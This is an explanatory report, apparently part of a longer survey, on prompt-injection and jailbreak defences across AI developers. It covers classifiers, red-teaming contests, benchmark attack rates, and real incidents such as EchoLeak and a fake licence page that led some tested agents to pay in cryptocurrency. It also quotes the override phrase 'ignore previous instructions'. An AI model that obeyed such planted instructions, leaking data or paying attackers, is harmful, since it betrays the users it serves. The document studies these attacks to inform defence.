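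That trend had begun earlier. When OpenAI replayed a large set of its employees' programming tasks, it found such signs in 2.56% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, 4.76% of GPT-6 Sol's and 8.83% of GPT-6 Astra's. A model that is more careful when it suspects a test could look more robust in tests than it is in use. The effect may be small for prompt injection, because a model that notices a planted instruction should ignore it whether or not the attack is real.

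## Anthropic's Claude models and tests that compare companies

Much of OpenAI's evidence comes from attackers it built itself. Anthropic publishes more results from outside testers and breaks them down by type of work and number of attempts, but it has disclosed less than OpenAI or Google about how it trains its models to resist injections.

Claude comes in several classes. Haiku is the cheapest, Sonnet is in the middle and Opus is more capable. Fable and Mythos, added in 2026, rank above Opus and are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is available only to approved organisations.

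### What Anthropic has disclosed about its training

Anthropic's clearest description of adversarial training for Claude is in a November 2025 post about Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click and fill in forms. During reinforcement learning, the company plants prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and not complying, even when they look urgent or official. The account is only a few sentences long and leaves out who or what writes the attacks, whether they change as Claude learns, and how much of the training they make up.

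The post also gives attack success rates for four models:

| Model in the browser | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards, which include classifiers that scan web content for injections, cut Sonnet 4.5's rate by 86%. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 without safeguards cut it by only 42%. Robustness training may explain part of that 42%, but Anthropic published no result for Opus 4.5 without that training.

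Anthropic gave its automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker tried and combined techniques already known to work, so the results are better evidence about familiar attacks than about new ones.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published much more about a filter that it trains on generated attacks, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The filter is meant to block universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer a series of dangerous questions, such as those someone would need answered to make a chemical weapon.

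They built the filter as follows:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what is allowed and what is not. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, and recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A language model writes many requests and answers of both kinds.
3. Other programs translate and rephrase these examples and disguise some of them as jailbreaks.
4. The developers train two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's request, and the other reads Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

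Because the constitution is written in plain language, the developers can add a new danger to it and generate fresh training data. Most of the attacks follow a recipe rather than being found by a search against the current classifier, so the method is closer to StruQ than to the min-max procedure.

In a first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of the classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers then built a less strict version and tested it on 10,000 generated jailbreaks, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

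A public challenge in February 2025 was harder than that static test. For a week, anyone could try to pass eight levels, each of which required getting the protected model to answer a forbidden question. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The system could be broken, but doing so took a lot of skilled labour.

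Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first system judged Claude's answer in isolation, so an answer could look harmless if its dangerous meaning depended on something earlier in the conversation. The new classifier reads the answer together with the conversation. Using it on everything would be expensive, so a cheap check screens all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious. If the cheap check adds a share *c*<sub>1</sub> to the model's computation, the full check adds *c*<sub>2</sub>, and a fraction *f* of the traffic needs both, then

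$$\text{added computation}=c_1+f\,c_2$$

If the lighter check adds 0.5% overhead, the full check adds 40%, and one exchange in 100 is passed on to the full check, the total overhead is 0.9%. These figures are illustrative, but Anthropic puts the real overhead at about 1%. Part of the saving in compute comes from probes, small classifiers that use internal activations Claude already computes. The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

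Anthropic's products now include blocking classifiers. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, all its recent leading models have them for chemical and biological weapons, and Fable 5 added new ones for topics such as cybersecurity. When a new classifier triggers in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happens in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which acknowledges that some of the requests are harmless. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%, because it counts whole sessions, covers more topics and includes justified interventions. Still, it suggests users notice these filters more often than the research figures imply.

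SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic judged the cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to break. With Opus 5.5, in September 2026, it chose to temporarily block more than it would like while it worked on reducing false alarms.

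### The public competitions

Constitutional Classifiers defend against jailbreaks. For prompt injection, the most useful comparisons between companies come from Gray Swan, the security company that made the Cygnet models. Gray Swan pays members of the public to attack AI agents.

Gray Swan's first large contest for agents took place in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and that more than 60,000 succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if it made the agent break a stated policy, for instance by revealing data without authorisation or making a forbidden payment. The contest included direct and indirect injections, and Gray Swan turned a selection of the successful attacks into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark.

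Dziemian and colleagues ran the later contest, which was limited to indirect injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios covering coding, tool use and the control of a computer's screen. The rules were stricter than in 2025, requiring an attack to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

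Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI helped write that study, so it is hard to dismiss the contest as one company's project. Several of the companies being compared therefore also knew a good deal about the test.

The contests were adaptive because contestants could see a model's responses and adjust their attacks. The benchmarks are static and reuse attacks that worked on earlier models, chosen because they transfer well between models.

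### Two benchmarks, two sets of figures

On ART, the older benchmark, a single attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100, while rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached as much as 92%. By spring 2026, the rate at 100 attempts was 6.0% for Opus 4.7 and 9.6% for its successor, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 then had the lowest rate of any model so far. Soon afterwards, Anthropic stopped reporting ART results because its models had little room left to improve on it, and it tested Sonnet 5 on a new benchmark.

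The replacement covers only indirect injection and has already changed once. Anthropic used 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in its system card for Opus 5. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The figures below are the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | 28 scenarios | 37 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
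| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

Fable 5's 2.8% comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Opus 5's rate more than doubled between the two columns, but the scenarios and attacks changed, and in the second test Opus 5 and Fable 5 also had their blocking classifiers switched on. Models are therefore best compared only within a column.

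The second card leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly. Those models do worse on the benchmark because some of the attacks were tailored to them, so leaving them out removes one unfair disadvantage from the comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro had that disadvantage in the first card, and Anthropic marked the model's result as not comparable.

### Screens, code and browsers

VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared Anthropic's disclosures for Opus 4.6 with those for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. OpenAI gave benchmark scores without showing how attacks fared over repeated attempts, and Google reported only relative improvements. Anthropic published more detailed results, which varied a lot with the task. When Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards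 and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded.

Later cards use 14 scenarios for the graphical interface. If the earlier test did too, the two percentages correspond to 11 and eight scenarios, so the safeguards stopped the attacker in three of them. On the later tests, again with 200 attempts at each scenario and no added safeguards, the attacker broke seven of the 14 scenarios with Opus 4.8 and one with Opus 5. Against Fable 5.1, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded. That is a big improvement in less than a year, even given the small number of scenarios.

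The zero in coding did not hold up so well. Anthropic's coding tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human ideas. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on new ones in the same scenarios. For the Fable 5.1 card, it also ran a stronger Shade, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks:

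| Success per attempt in coding, with thinking on | Original Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

These probes inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before Claude acts on it. They helped a great deal, but with them on, the stronger attacker still succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in every scenario.

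Anthropic considers this threat model highly permissive because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each. The objection about training is a good one, since a stranger planting text in a code library doesn't know what the user will ask for. The number of attempts matters less when nine in ten succeed. Both attackers faced the same scenarios, so the scenarios can't explain why the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 90.9%, and the low figure mostly reflected a weak attacker.

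### When one safeguard undermines another

Fable 5.1's figures arose because its cybersecurity classifier flagged most of the requests in the coding test and redirected them to Opus 4.8, which is easier to fool. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 with the original Shade and about 64% with the stronger version. Every successful attack with the stronger version was among the requests Opus 4.8 answered, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success.

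A filter against misuse by the user therefore made the product more vulnerable to a third party. The results don't show that Fable 5.1 by itself is immune, because it received only the requests that the classifier let through, and the most dangerous injections may well be the ones that look most like hacking. Opus 5 was also slightly less robust to the original Shade in the later card, where 2.68% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.56% in its own card. This probably has the same cause, because Opus 4.8 answered 57% of Opus 5's requests in the second test.

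The problem didn't appear on the Gray Swan benchmark, where Opus 4.8 answered 23% of the requests and was fooled about as rarely as Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

In the browser, the safeguards worked as intended. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, and the attacker got ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, 29.7% against Mythos 5, 3.7% against Opus 5 and 0.9% against Sonnet 5. VentureBeat reports 50.7% for the older Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview. Attacks therefore succeeded about five times as often against Mythos 5 as against Mythos Preview, even though Mythos 5 is the more capable model.

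No attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode, which adds the probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder suggested on this basis that the problem may be solved. But the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of environments, because the upper limit is about 3/*n* when none of *n* independent trials succeeds. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested. For the next version of the test, with 110 environments, the attacks had been developed against Opus 4.7, so they were not adapted to the newer models or to auto mode.

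There is less published evidence on the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions only the improvement.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November and are again one model. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mythos differs only in having more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Given the experience with Fable 5.1, an injection result for one may not hold for the other.

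### Why GPT-5.6 looks worse in Anthropic's card

OpenAI reported large gains in robustness for GPT-5.6. But in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. They succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol ten times as often as against Opus 5. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and chose which results to publish, so the comparison deserves close scrutiny.

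Part of the conflict arises because the companies measure different things. OpenAI's best-known figure, 0.05%, is for direct injections, which the Gray Swan benchmark doesn't cover. The two companies roughly agree on how often a single indirect injection succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own tests gave 3.77%, and the Gray Swan benchmark gave 3.1%. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's figure describes its test environments, not the chance of a breach in a product.

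GPT-Red reliably broke GPT-5.5 and had much less success against GPT-5.6, but the two models performed almost equally against Gray Swan's attacks.

Safeguards can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score. Anthropic tested Claude without added protection but tested the rival models through their public services, which may have had some, so any effect would have favoured OpenAI. Bias on Anthropic's part is also an unconvincing explanation, because OpenAI reported an even worse result for GPT-5.6 Sol on a Gray Swan test in its card for GPT-6 Astra, 27.0% within 15 attempts.

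The source of the attacks is a more likely explanation. GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's injections, and GPT-Red or related models supplied the attacks for most of OpenAI's tests, whereas people wrote the attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark. If the training taught GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red's style more than injections in general, the model would improve a lot on OpenAI's tests and very little on Gray Swan's, a pattern also seen in many malware detectors.

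Results for the cheaper versions of GPT-5.6 support the same conclusion. In OpenAI's tests, Luna was slightly more robust than Terra, which was slightly more robust than Sol. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the order is reversed and the gaps are wide, with Luna failing more than twice as often as Sol. All three may have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks about equally well, while only the larger model could apply some of what it learned to unfamiliar attacks. This explanation is a guess, but two tests of the same ability seem unlikely to rank the models in opposite orders.

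OpenAI also replayed human attacks from the public contest, and none worked on GPT-5.6, a result that doesn't fit so neatly. The benchmark in Anthropic's card may be harder, because it has a new set of scenarios and Gray Swan picked attacks that transfer well. OpenAI also helped with the contest and could have prepared its models for attacks of that kind. Anthropic could have done the same, and it regularly uses Gray Swan's tools, which might inflate Claude's scores. Running GPT-Red on Claude, and the full Gray Swan set on matched GPT models with and without the training, would settle much of this, but neither experiment has been published.

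### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for 15, may look inconsistent. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 15 of them would give

$$1-(1-0.031)^{15}\approx 38\%$$

which is almost twice the measured rate. The calculation goes wrong because it treats all scenarios as equally hard. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario *i*, then the average success rate within *k* attempts, over *n* scenarios, is

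$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

where *p̄* is the average of the *p<sub>i</sub>*. The two sides are equal for *k* above 1 only if every scenario has the same *p<sub>i</sub>*.

Suppose that an attempt succeeds 14% of the time in 22% of the scenarios, and never in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is 0.22 × 14%, or 3.1%. At least one of fifteen attempts succeeds in about 90% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, so the overall rate is 0.22 × 90%, or about 20%. Both numbers match the measured ones. The real scenarios surely don't divide so cleanly, and attacks that share a trick also tend to fail together, which lowers the total further.

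On ART, 4.7% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 34% and 63%, so the gap grows with the number of attempts.

This is only partly good news for users. In the example, an attacker succeeds nine times out of ten against users whose work resembles the vulnerable scenarios, and those users can't tell this from the 3.1% average.

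By October 2026, the reported attack success rates for 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test of indirect prompt injection were 0.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 1.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan updates the benchmark regularly, so the three models may not have faced the same version. The difference between Gemini and Fable is too small to interpret without knowing whether they did. The difference between Astra and the other two is probably large enough to be meaningful anyway.

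## Attacks on assistants in use

The attack success rates that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish come from tests. There is much less evidence about real attacks. Researchers have reported flaws in several assistants, and security teams have found planted instructions on web pages and in emails, but hardly any of these reports can show whether an assistant obeyed a real attacker and harmed its user.

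### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, the security company Aim told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's chats and documents. The flaw, which Aim called EchoLeak, let an attacker steal data without the victim clicking on anything.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that had already worked on a dozen products. The attacker's instructions reach the model, which looks up private data and puts it into a web address on the attacker's server. The data leaks when something opens that address.

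Willison points out that such an attack works only if the assistant can read private data, read text from strangers, and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities stops the theft, even if the model still obeys the planted instruction. Google's refusal to display images from external addresses in Gemini works on the same principle.

Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and GCVE's public record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), listed no exploitation as of 14 June 2025. The record also rates the attack as automatable.

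Windows Central reports that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations more exposed, and that Microsoft updated its products and added further defences. These changes could include a filter, a limit on what Copilot may access, or a retrained model. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a serious flaw can reach a major product, but it provides none about adversarial training.

### Launch flaws in Comet and Atlas

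Brave, which makes a competing web browser, found that web pages could carry hidden commands for Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. If a user asked Comet to summarise such a page, it might follow the commands and expose private data such as the user's emails. Brave later got commands into Comet through images as well. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reports these findings but does not mention any victims or describe Perplexity's fix.

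OpenAI launched its Atlas browser on 21 October 2025. The company's security chief said it had rewarded the model during training for ignoring malicious instructions and had added several layers of safeguards. Within two days, users were posting successful attacks. In one, a button on a web page made the agent copy a malicious link to the user's clipboard, where the user might later paste it without looking. Nolan presents these as demonstrations and mentions no victims.

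The training at launch had evidently not been enough, though a few demonstrations can't show how many other attacks it stopped. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* reports that OpenAI retrained Atlas that December in response to attacks its own automated attacker had found. The retraining may or may not have also fixed the launch flaws.

Atlas also limits what a fooled agent can do. In logged-out mode it works without the user's passwords, and in watch mode the user has to confirm sensitive actions such as payments. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, who doubts that automated red-teaming can do more than catch obvious failures. Eriksen wants clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow. Britain's National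 Cyber Security Centre similarly warned that month that injection may never be fully preventable, and advised organisations to limit the damage it can do.

Researchers were still attacking agents successfully in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four teams that did so within ten days that month. One of their targets was Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic had trained on prompt injections in simulated web pages.

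### What a billion web pages contain

To find out which attacks people actually try, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and checked the matches partly by hand, because many came from articles about prompt injection.

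They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two search services for internet-connected machines supplied another 3,300 or so. The combined collection of 15,387 breaks down as follows, with some injections counted in more than one row:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stopping AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
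| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI program | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or job applicant | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Fewer than one injection in a thousand, 13 in all, was designed to steal data. Nine of these targeted the system's own instructions, and four targeted secrets. Most of the other injections were aimed at programs that collect web content in bulk, and in about 80% of the Common Crawl cases the site's operator had put them there. Many were more like attempts to keep those programs out than attacks on users.

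The count has no category for payment fraud, and its search for known English phrases misses unusual wording, other languages and text inside pictures. Khodayari and colleagues also point out that a malicious site could show its injection only to AI agents and serve Common Crawl a clean page. These gaps make the method least likely to find careful attackers who are trying to steal money.

To test whether the injections worked, the researchers chose 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, giving them each page in four formats. They checked all 5,200 answers by hand. Small open models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of runs, and commercial models whose weights are not public did so in five of 800, or 0.6%. In six of the 5,200 answers, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

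Across all the models, injections worked 3.9% of the time when the page arrived as plain text and 1.1% of the time when the model received the page's code, which can reveal that the injected text was hidden. Part of that drop occurred because the longer input made some models fail before they produced a usable answer, not because they resisted the injection.

These low rates are weak evidence of how the models would hold up against skilled attackers. The test used a static collection of mostly crude injections, and 54 templates account for 95% of the full collection. The models also had no tools, so they couldn't have sent an email or made a payment.

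Google ran a similar search on monthly Common Crawl snapshots of two to three billion pages each and published the results in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to manipulate search results, and text meant to help or deter AI readers. One page was written to lure AI programs to another that never finishes loading. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated, and some instructions to delete a user's files looked like pranks or experiments that were unlikely to work.

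Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals, so the increase could be from a very small base, and it did not say how many injections worked.

### Fraud aimed at agents

Security companies have found more serious attempts, although they also sell protection against such attacks. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes web pages written to make an agent donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a stranger. In December 2025, the team found a scam advert containing hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad-checking system in use.

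In April 2026, another security company, Forcepoint, reported ten more live injections, whose aims included fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that give access to online services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes a Forcepoint researcher as saying that a browser assistant that can only summarise pages poses little risk.

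Zscaler's study of two campaigns against AI agents provides the best evidence on whether a fraud worked. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that one campaign used a fake software documentation page, which told agents working on a programming task that they had to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler tried the page on its own agent with 26 different models, and four paid, including versions of Llama and Gemini.

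Zscaler also checked the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet, which had received some payments but none for the amount requested on the page, according to SC Media. So there is no sign that a real agent paid, although the laboratory test shows that some could have. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

Attackers have also put prompt injections in emails. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing email with a dangerous attachment for the human reader and hidden text for the reader's assistant. An assistant that obeyed the text would describe the email as genuine or urgent in its summary. Mascellino notes in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

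Some attacks on AI models use invisible characters to hide instructions that models can read but people can't see. Microsoft (2026) found phishers using the same characters to break up words such as "funding" so that mail filters would miss those words. Detections rose sharply in February 2026 and stayed high on weekdays for about three months. Evading a filter to deceive a person is an older kind of attack, so this fits the argument that real attackers prefer simple, familiar methods.

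### Why the effect of training is hard to isolate

Suppose a company could count every successful attack on its assistant. That number would still depend on several things besides the model:

$$S = A \times f \times m \times p$$

Here *A* is the number of attempted injections, *f* the share that get past the filters, *m* the share of these that the model follows, and *p* the share of followed instructions that permissions and user confirmations do not stop. Adversarial training is meant to lower *m*.

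Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts (*A*), filters let through 5% (*f*), the model obeys 10% of those (*m*), and permissions stop half of the resulting actions. The expected number of successful attacks (*S*) is then 25. It falls to 2.5 if training cuts *m* to 1%, or if the model stays the same and attackers make only 1,000 attempts. Outsiders cannot tell which change caused such a fall, because they see neither *A* nor *f*, and they learn of successful attacks only when someone notices and reports them.

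Companies rarely publish the attempts they block. In July 2026, Microsoft began testing a feature that quarantines emails it identifies as injections before an assistant can process them, according to a company notice. This should protect users, but the quarantined emails don't test the model's training because they never reach the model. Google's tests of its Workspace defences, which Gavish describes, use simulated attacks, so they don't measure how often real attackers try.

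The products also change too quickly for incident reports to accumulate on any one model. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so even a few months of reports would cover several models with different training and safeguards.

A company could get a much clearer answer by comparing the same assistant with and without adversarial training on real traffic, much as Google did with RETVec in Gmail. None of the three companies appears to have published such a comparison for an assistant. A company could run both versions on stored traffic, without letting either take actions, and count how often each followed a real prompt injection. This would avoid leaving some users with the weaker model, which would be hard to justify.

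### Strong defences or little interest

The lack of confirmed victims could mean that the defences work. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before anyone is known to have used it, commercial models almost always ignored the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected, and 22 of the 26 models in Zscaler's test did not pay. But the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' collection were mostly crude, and Zscaler's result is only partly reassuring because an attacker can reach many agents with one page and needs only some of them to pay.

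Attackers may also have had little reason to try, partly because ordinary phishing still works on people. Researchers had published much better methods of data theft in 2025, but Google found no significant use of them on the web. Google's explanation is that injection used to be difficult and that a compromised assistant often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably.

Criminals' lack of interest is the better-supported explanation for the scarcity of attacks, at least up to early 2026. If strong defences were the main reason, skilled researchers should have had trouble breaking the same products, and they mostly haven't. The two explanations also overlap, because training that makes an attack harder gives criminals another reason to stick with phishing.

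Criminals' interest in injection attacks seems to be growing. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that criminals are developing injection tools, including some that use calendar invitations, and advertising them on closed forums. Prices start at about $150 a month, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). An advert doesn't prove that a tool works, but at that price a criminal would need few successes to cover the cost. If attempts become common and confirmed thefts remain rare, the case that the defences are working will be much stronger than it is now.
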